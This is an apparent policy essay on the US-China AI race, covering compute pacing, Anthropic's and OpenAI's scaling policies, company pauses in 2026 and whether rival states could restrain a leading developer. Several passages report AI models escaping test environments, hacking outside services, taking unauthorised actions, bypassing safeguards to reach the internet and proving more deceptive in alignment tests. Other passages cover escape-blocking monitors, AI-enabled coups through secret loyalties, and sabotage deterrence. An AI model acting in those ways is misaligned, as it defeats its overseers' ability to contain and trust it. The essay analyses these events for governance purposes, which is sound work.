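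With so much less compute, a Chinese developer should do research at about 53% of the US speed. Yet Chinese models have stayed roughly the same distance behind since 2023, so they have improved about as fast as US models. Some of the other 47% presumably comes from US help that would fade in a pause. Some comes from efficiency, as Epoch AI notes that developers short of compute learn to get more out of it, and some may come from knowing which approaches have already worked for others.

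After a complete US pause, a lead of six and a half months would last about 12 months if all of the 47% faded, and six and a half months if none of it did. The 12-month figure agrees with the AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year, although both rest on rough guesses.

The same calculation weakens one of Parrack's claims. A US developer that cut its research compute to China's level would run at 53% of its old speed. The Chinese developer would keep its own 53% and about half of the help it gets from the US, so it would run at about 78%. The lead would still shrink, because the Chinese developer would be copying as well as doing its own research, while the US developer would rely on its own research alone. But the lead would take around two years to disappear, a long time in this industry, so the loss from pacing looks tolerable on these numbers.

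In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. In their example, a company starts at 64%. By the square-root rule, a 15% cap would roughly halve its research speed. Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The US could give up about that much progress before China drew level, but only if nearly half of China's speed depended on the US. Larsen and Dean don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

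### What could undo the advantage in compute?

Parrack considers three ways his argument might fail, one of which is that China might pool its compute while the US can't. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this as the decisive issue: "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are." The largest US training runs then used about 100,000 chips, and CSIS judged that China had enough to match them despite having less compute overall.

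*Why America Wins* puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5 to 10%, DeepSeek's at barely 1%, and China's as a whole at 15%. In the paper's scenario, China gathers two thirds of its compute into one national project, which would then have at least as much as OpenAI.

The answer depends on how much the ratio of US to Chinese compute has changed since then. At a ratio of nine to one, any US company with more than a ninth of the US total has more compute than all of China. If Google still has a fifth of the US total, as those older figures imply, it has 1.8 times as much as China would have with all its compute pooled, and Google's research would be about a third faster. OpenAI would be roughly level with China. Pooling therefore removes most of the advantage that Parrack relies on, but it doesn't put China far ahead. It would also leave Chinese companies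 with few chips to serve their customers. CSIS expects pooling to get harder, since on current trends a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030.

Export controls could also fail while the US is going slowly. By the square-root rule, a Chinese developer that doubled its compute would do research 41% faster, and one that increased its compute 3.5 times would erase the US developer's advantage. Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028 is similar: the US leaves the loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up quickly. But the loopholes do the same harm if the US is racing. Developers also need time to buy, ship and install hundreds of thousands of chips, so failing controls threaten a two-year pause much more than a six-month one. A government that ordered its own companies to slow down would also have good reason to tighten the controls at the same time.

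Finally, the US could misjudge the race and let China pull ahead. The AI Futures Project answers that the US can speed up again if Chinese dominance looks imminent. Suppose the US restarts two months behind. If its research is 1.9 times as fast as China's, it gains 0.9 months on China each month and catches up in a little over two months.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a plan in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if the others don't pause too. Irving admits that such a promise is hard to keep, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies don't usually do. A government trying to decide whether China has caught up faces the same problem.

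### Can a developer lose its lead for good?

A restart only helps if the US can still catch up. Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, thinks it might not be able to. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes him contrasting the AI race with the Cold War, when the US could close a missile gap by building more missiles. Brose argues that better AI builds better AI, so a country that falls behind also improves more slowly, and he warns of "losing a lead that is never recoverable". He concludes that the US can't slow down. Croucher likewise thinks America should accelerate once AI starts building AI.

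Brose is right that, between two developers with equal compute and no copying, the one behind goes through the same stages later and never closes the gap. If the one behind has more compute, the result depends on whether that speeds up its research more than better models speed up the leader's. Suppose China is ahead and the US has the 1.9-fold advantage from compute. The US catches up if China's better models make research less than 1.9 times as fast as the US models do, and falls further behind if the figure is above 1.9.

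To turn this into months, suppose that research speed doubles each time AI advances by *D* months' worth of progress at today's pace. The US can then recover from any deficit smaller than about 0.93*D*. If doubling takes a year's worth of progress, the US could fall 11 months behind and still come back. If it takes three months' worth, the limit is under three months, and if it takes one month's worth, the limit is four weeks. So a lost lead is recoverable while self-improvement is weak and may be final once it is strong. (A US developer in second place could also distil or steal from the Chinese leader, though a developer in sight of a permanent lead would probably stop publishing its models.)

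The evidence so far suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, but not yet that strongly. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI discussed the leading companies' published figures. He was most struck that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on the company's coding tool every month. He took this as a sign that they found the tool very useful, but not as strong evidence of a software intelligence explosion within six months. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed is more worrying. It is still consistent with a doubling that takes something like a year's worth of progress, which would leave the US plenty of room to recover from a small mistake.

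Brose's argument that a lost lead is gone for good also doesn't apply to a leader that slows down and restarts while it is still ahead. If the US resumed with a two-month lead, self-improvement and its compute would both work in its favour. The argument is therefore a reason to end a pause before the lead is lost. It counts against pausing only if the leader can't tell when it needs to restart, or can't bring itself to do so.

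### When to pause

If this is right, misjudging an early pause is less dangerous than misjudging a late one. Later on, the leader has more to lose, and it also has less time because the follower may reach the stage where AI speeds up research during the pause. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and the follower's speed doubles halfway through closing that gap. The follower covers the first half in four months and the second in two, so it catches up in six months instead of eight. A leader that pauses late should therefore plan to restart with a wider margin than one that pauses now.

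Safety researchers, by contrast, prefer a later pause, because they can learn more from later models and use them for more of the work. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start at about the point it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think starting aggressive pacing today would clearly be good, and others think it would make no difference or help slightly, but all want to try moderate pacing now so that companies and officials learn how to do it.

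The group is not sure that an early slowdown would waste a lead the US will need later, because of the risk of theft. If US companies race ahead with their current security, China may steal the most dangerous models soon after the companies finish them. If they slow down and use the time to improve their security, they could have a longer lead when they finish those models than if they had hurried. This argument works only if security improves faster than the lead shrinks, which no company has yet shown.

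Waiting is also risky, because a government that plans to pause at the last moment may change its mind or recognize the moment only after it has passed. Leicht thinks that halting and then resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder, and prefers a pace that the government can raise or lower. The leader can then see how the follower responds to a small slowdown before trying a larger one. If US developers ran at three-quarters speed for six months and Chinese progress also slowed noticeably, they would have the first real measurement of how much China depends on them. Based on the figures in the table above, the experiment would shorten their lead by at most a month and a half.

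## Have rivals made leading developers less cautious?

US developers stopped training or held models back several times in 2026, usually without waiting for one another, and Anthropic also withdrew a promise to pause. If close rivals make a leader less careful, there should be some sign of it in when the companies stopped, how long they stopped for and which rivals they had in mind. No government has yet tested this directly by ordering its developers to run at three-quarters speed to see how a rival responds.

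### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. It required stricter safeguards as models became more capable, and Anthropic committed to pausing development or release if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

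The promise always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

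On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the promise. The company now argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But no competitor had yet forced Anthropic to choose between pausing and keeping up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, still describes that situation as one that "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

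Rivals were also only part of the explanation. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the safeguards were also beyond any single company. A RAND report had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A developer with no rivals would have had the same trouble with its tests and security, but it could have stopped work until it solved these problems, which Anthropic didn't think it could reasonably do.

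Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, which it sets out in an appendix on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
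| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has the risk under control | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that coincides with AI progress doubling in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Neither promise to delay applies until a model meets this definition.

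Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead writes the argument from lead time into company policy. The promise treats domestic and foreign competitors alike. If a highly capable model had arrived in November, OpenAI, which was roughly level with Anthropic, would have released Anthropic from the promise long before Moonshot did.

A Chinese developer matters more to the promise to match careful competitors. That promise applies only if Anthropic has evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model is being careful. If six months counts as soon, a careless developer six months behind could release Anthropic from the promise even if OpenAI and Google were both being careful. This differs from the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team in third place doesn't normally affect the leader's precautions.

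In April, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it might pause in other situations too. The current wording, that it "would strongly consider" doing so, commits it to very little, but the pauses that followed didn't depend on the promises in the appendix.

### What the critics said

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later decided it was better than the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and eventually used the exception, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse.

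Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that announcing the change was more honest than quietly breaking the promise later, but he thinks people had relied on that promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Some told Habryka the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state hackers. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the new version, concedes it was easy to get this impression but points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

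The disagreement is more about the effects of dropping the old rules than about whether Anthropic should have kept them. Even Habryka thinks they were unworkable. Mowshowitz expects the change to make other developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and to make agreements between companies or governments harder to reach. If he is right, competition makes developers less cautious partly because of what they expect of each other. Anthropic acted on its expectation that rivals would not hold back, which gave them a reason to expect the same of Anthropic.

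Mowshowitz also promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic later paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of the RSP, in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

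OpenAI's policy resembles Anthropic's old policy more than its new one. OpenAI starts from strict requirements and may relax them if a rival is reckless, while Anthropic now starts from looser requirements and tightens them if it is well ahead or its rivals are careful. OpenAI's policy is safer in one respect, because having a close rival is not enough reason to relax the requirements.

A follower doesn't have to be close to the leader to trigger the clause, which applies when a rival's system reaches a fixed level of danger, whatever the leader has by then. A Chinese developer six months behind could reach that level and let anyone download the model. OpenAI could then argue that strict safeguards on its own equivalent model no longer protect anybody, since people who want to misuse such a model can use the Chinese one. That argument wouldn't justify fewer safeguards on OpenAI's newest model,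 which would be more dangerous than anything the follower had released.

### What the companies held back in 2026

The main cases in 2026 were:

| When | What stopped | For how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | General release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until a similar model came out | The model's hacking ability |
| June | Access to two Anthropic models | 19 days | A US government order |
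| Summer | Some of OpenAI's training | Two weeks, and longer for the largest runs | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| Summer | Training of unreleased Anthropic models | Several weeks | Two incidents, one of them during a British government test |
| August | Release of OpenAI's Astra | No more than five weeks | The model's hacking ability |
| September | Planned October release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved it and released a successor in November | Poor results in alignment tests |
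| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard |

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview fits the argument from lead time fairly well. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Amodei wrote that the model "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, so Anthropic had lead time in the capability that worried it.

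Anthropic visibly lost ground by holding the model back, but only briefly. OpenAI held the record on Epoch's index in May. Anthropic took it in June with Claude Fable 5, which was in the same class as Mythos and had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

### Nineteen days without the best models

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The order became an unplanned test of what a developer loses by halting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says the department cited undefined national security concerns. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says the order forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, which remained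 unavailable until 1 July.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have suffered much from the 19 days when customers lost access. In mid-July Fable 5 still had the highest score on Epoch's index. The company had two profitable quarters in a row before it proposed slowing down in September, and it went public in November. The customers evidently came back, or others replaced them.

However, this was an easy test. The order affected sales but let Anthropic's researchers keep working, so it didn't show how much a company would lose by halting development. Nobody could blame Anthropic for the interruption, and OpenAI couldn't take full advantage of it because the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. A company that chose to withdraw its best models while its rivals sold theirs freely could lose much more.

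The order also shows the government restricting its own leading developer while Chinese companies were about five months behind. Fear of losing the US lead could have given officials a reason to leave Anthropic alone, or a reason to restrict it, since cutting off foreign users makes a model harder to copy. The government explained too little about the order to show whether this fear motivated it.

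### From incidents to pauses

The companies' attitudes changed quickly over the summer. In early June OpenAI said that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, and a day later Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

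AI systems had behaved alarmingly in between. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. It continued to treat its environment as a simulation after seeing evidence of a connection to the live internet.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, attributes the *Pacing the Frontier* letter to these incidents. The letter's signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. The AI Daily Brief quoted a sentence in which the signatories explain why they wanted government help: "The world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace."

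The companies then paused without those tools. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) were still on hold in mid-August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic revealed around the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

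OpenAI delayed the release of Astra, a model that had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" hacking ability, the more serious of the two danger levels in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI told the administration about the delay voluntarily. OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, five weeks later. The wait hadn't driven many people away, since demand was so high that the company temporarily stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

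That month, OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and worse at staying within authorised tasks.

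Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) ("Two AI giants call for slower AI development on the same day") reports that OpenAI has since called the September pause a real competitive setback. On the public record, the setback looks small, since OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic by mid-November. OpenAI may have lost customers or research time that no index measures, but it kept its place at the frontier after the pauses.

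### The November delay

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Unlike the summer pauses, this delay was not a response to an incident. Amodei said the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment before training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

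This is also the case in which a company most openly measured its caution against its rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay in which he calls six weeks "very substantial". He compares it with the gap between US companies, which is rarely more than a few months, and with their lead over Chinese models, which is rarely more than six to 12 months.

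Six weeks was about a fifth of the measured lead over China, but more than five times as long as OpenAI took to match Fable 5.2. A company that paused only for as long as its lead over its nearest rival would have paused very briefly.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay was harmless, or that a safer model would be worth more. Either way, the fear that a pause will ruin a company looks exaggerated for a pause of this length.

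The delay may also be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. A reader who replied to StanislavKrym asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't check whether this is true. Lifland estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. It probably doesn't meet Mowshowitz's test of a pause that is extended and involves a significant sacrifice.

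Many employees at both companies evidently don't think this is enough. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported on 24 November that many of them no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had reportedly struggled to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

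### Did closer rivals mean less caution?

The leading companies were not most careful when their lead over China was longest, so their caution does not simply follow that lead. In February, when the best Chinese model was further behind than in July, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their training in the summer, just after the gap had been at its narrowest.

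The gaps between domestic rivals were small all year, so they don't explain the timing either. If second place were worth nothing, as in the harshest version of the 2013 model, companies this close together would take almost no precautions that slowed them down. Instead, they stopped repeatedly and stayed near the front, so they could evidently tolerate being second for a few weeks.

The incidents explain the timing much better. They gave the companies something specific to fix and probably made a halt easier to justify to employees and investors. The companies also did some safety work in that time. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. But Steven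 Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing, and that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify, instead of ad hoc decisions.

Rivals may still have shortened the pauses. Incidents prompt a company to stop, but it may resume after two weeks because it fears losing customers to a better model. According to Nolan, the companies compete to look the most attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave. The most obvious alternative for those customers is another US company with an equally good model, so the pressure to keep them comes mainly from domestic rivals.

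The companies' own requests also suggest that rivals make them less cautious. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman wanted rivals to join a pause and matched Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days it asks for across the industry. If Anthropic means both figures, competition accounts for the difference of 46 to 76 days. If it asks for more than it wants because it doesn't expect to get it, the effect of competition is smaller.

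Two older cases better fit the simple idea that developers are more cautious when they have a larger lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent months on testing and safety work before releasing it in March 2023. No other company had released a model as good by then. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller. By then OpenAI, a domestic rival, had released ChatGPT.

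Even this case doesn't clearly show that rivals made Anthropic less cautious. Anthropic had held Claude back to avoid speeding up the AI race. Once others had similar models, releasing Claude would speed up the race less, so Anthropic had less reason to wait. But it may also have become less willing to accept the commercial cost of waiting.

### Other reasons to slow down

Some of this caution may have little to do with safety or rivals. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and an AI system that attacks other companies is a serious liability for a business in that position. OpenAI was also short of computing power by then, and pausing training can free chips for paying customers, which makes the pause less expensive.

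Members of Congress were also stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Anthropic's November delay ends around when a new Congress takes its seats, and at least one LessWrong reader found the timing suspicious. A company that expects regulation has good reason to show that it can restrain itself, or to influence the rules by following its own version first.

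None of these motives makes a pause useless. Even a pause meant to please investors gives engineers time to find faults. But commercial and political motives may not last. If investors lose interest or Congress passes nothing, a company that paused with them in mind has less reason to pause again, and its rivals will be as close as before.

Another reader who replied to StanislavKrym suggested that by November US companies worried less about Chinese developers catching up and felt freer to slow down, because they had made distillation much harder and had begun to speed up their own research with AI. This explanation fits the growth in the measured gap between July and November, but not the summer pauses, which the companies made before the gap had grown.

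### China as a reason and as an excuse

People who oppose slowing down often cite China, but the measured gap doesn't always support their argument. Someone who cites China to reject even a six-week delay must distrust the measurements, expect many more delays to follow, or have another reason for wanting to go fast.

The China argument may also have little influence by itself, since Amodei endorsed slowing down without changing his view of China. In his November essay, he uses China only as an argument against a complete stop, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

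Not everyone believes the companies want to slow down. When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he didn't think the call was genuine and that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The two pauses since then count somewhat against his view. But if he is right about the motive, a company could keep blaming its rivals for a pace it would have chosen anyway, and removing the foreign rival would make little difference to that pace.

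### The hydrogen bomb

The record of 2026 is mostly about companies with domestic rivals, so it can't show what a government would do if a foreign follower suddenly came closer. The US faced that situation on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, about four years after the first American test. That July, the CIA had estimated that the most likely date was mid-1953.

American scientists had discussed a far more powerful hydrogen bomb for years without making it a priority. After the Soviet test, the physicist Edward Teller and others pressed for an all-out effort. The General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, unanimously opposed it in October. Most members thought the US should never build the weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the US to invite other countries to join it in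 pledging not to develop one. They argued that the US could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, and that American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting with his advisers that lasted about seven minutes. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, recounted in *The H-Bomb Decision* (1969) that Truman asked them whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and he replied that in that case the US had no choice.

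The US still had a very large lead, with well over 100 atomic bombs when the Soviet Union had barely begun to build any. The Soviet Union had shown only that it could repeat what the US did in 1945, but that was enough to overcome the advice of the US government's own scientific committee. This is much stronger evidence for a link between close followers and recklessness than anything in Anthropic's policy, though here, too, several people had wanted the weapon before the Soviet test and could now use a rival to justify it. The committee's objections were also mostly moral and military, while an AI developer may worry that its own system might escape its control.

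Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the US could have waited for signs of a Soviet hydrogen bomb and still responded in time. The US tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller and less advanced one in August 1953, and a bomb of comparable design only in November 1955.

American restraint probably wouldn't have stopped the Soviet programme. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and his deputy Beria would have taken it for a trick or a sign of weakness. But York's argument depends on the US noticing a Soviet test and having time to react, not on Soviet goodwill. American aircraft detected the 1949 test by collecting radioactive dust over the Pacific. A rival's training run leaves no such trace, so a leading AI developer that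 waited for proof might get it only when the rival released the model.

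## Could capable followers restrain a reckless leader?

The Soviet bomb that led Truman to approve the hydrogen bomb also ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. From then on, a US president thinking of using them had to consider how the Soviet Union might respond. The argument for followers as a counterweight is similarly that a follower that makes the leading AI developer hurry may also stop it from doing whatever it likes.

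A reckless leader can use powerful AI to take power, at home or over other countries, or cut corners and accidentally lose control of its AI. Followers might restrain it by denying it a monopoly, threatening sabotage, exposing hazards that it plays down, or offering its customers and allies an alternative. How well this works depends on how good the follower's AI is, how much of the leader's work the follower can see, how fast it can react, and how much it is willing to risk. The case to test is a follower six to nine months behind, roughly where China's best developers are now.

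### Denying the leader a monopoly

The extreme form of monopoly is a "decisive strategic advantage", which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as a country's ability to secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power, and to keep that ability indefinitely. For instance, a country with the only superhuman AI scientists might learn to locate its rivals' missile submarines and shoot down any missiles they launched. A rival with similar AI could search its own forces for the same weaknesses and fix them.

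To restrain a reckless leader, a follower needs comparable AI before the leader has used its own to gain a military advantage. A follower nine months behind is therefore well placed to counter weapons that take years to build, but poorly placed to counter cyberattacks. Suppose the leader's AI designs a missile defence that takes three years to build. The follower would have equally good AI for more than two of those years, and could use it to design missiles that get through. But if the leader's AI finds a way to disable the follower's command network within a week, nine months is much too long.

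In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND strategist Mazarr expects most advantages to come slowly. He thinks superintelligence will emerge unevenly from a thousand small steps, and that discoveries will take years to test and manufacture. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, worry more about an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. They quote Sam Altman's remark about doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month. If a leader reached the one-year pace six months before its follower, it would gain five years' worth of progress in that time, or sixty years' worth at the one-month pace.

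Even a follower too far behind to catch up in AI may have nuclear weapons. To overcome them, the leader would have to be confident that it could limit the damage from retaliation to a level it could accept. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. They are less sure themselves, and compare people who speculate about this to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

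If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons are the main restraint on a reckless leader. Russia would be about as hard to conquer as China, despite its weak AI programme. A national AI programme adds to a country's protection only if the country needs better AI to keep its nuclear deterrent working.

### A seizure of power at home

A foreign follower is less useful as a restraint if the leader wants power in its own country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do their jobs could remove that check. The researchers worry most about AI that is openly loyal to one person, AI with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the best systems.

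China's developers can do little about any of these in the US. If an American company hid a secret loyalty in a model for the US armed forces, experts at other American companies would be best placed to find it, and they might get permission to inspect the model. Congress wouldn't let a Chinese company inspect it. Americans could download a Chinese model to help them resist a coup, but it would be six months behind and have no access to the government's own systems. A close foreign rival might even help somebody who wanted to seize power, because emergency powers are easier to justify when a country seems about to lose a race.

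### The threat of sabotage

The best-known version of the argument that followers could restrain a leader comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would disable a rival's project before it achieved a monopoly on superintelligence, because the power would expect to be dominated if the rival succeeded and to share in the catastrophe if the rival lost control. Knowing this, the rival would hold back. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

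The threat has several levels. A state starts by spying on its rival. If it finds a threatening project, it can secretly sabotage training runs, then attack the data centres openly with cyberweapons, then use missiles, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. At each level, the rival has a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja consider current AI projects easy targets. The data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

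To carry out any of these attacks, a follower needs good spies, time to react and the will to risk a war, but it doesn't need a frontier model. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. A country's ability to restrain the leader may therefore depend more on its hackers and missiles than on its AI developers.

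Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare the proposal with nuclear deterrence and find it much shakier. The main differences are:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threat of AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A step in the rival's research |
| Warning | Radar and satellites detect missiles | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them isn't |
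| Effect of the response | Devastation | Probably a delay |
| Danger if nobody attacks | Small, since the weapons don't launch themselves | The AI may escape human control |

### Can a follower see what the leader is doing?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, although US intelligence agencies had watched Chinese AI for years.

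When the US is the leader, though, China has to monitor American developers, and Arnold thinks that is easier than the reverse. US companies are easier to penetrate, and American society is more open. The Chinese government would have a fair chance of finding out whether Anthropic or OpenAI had automated its research.

The follower would also get false alarms. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any quarter that the leader has started an intelligence recursion. The follower's spies detect a real one 80% of the time, and wrongly report one in 10% of the quarters without one. In 1,000 quarters they would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about six alarms in seven would be false. These numbers are invented, but any search for a rare event has this problem. A government that attacked at every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects, though it might act too late if it waited for certainty.

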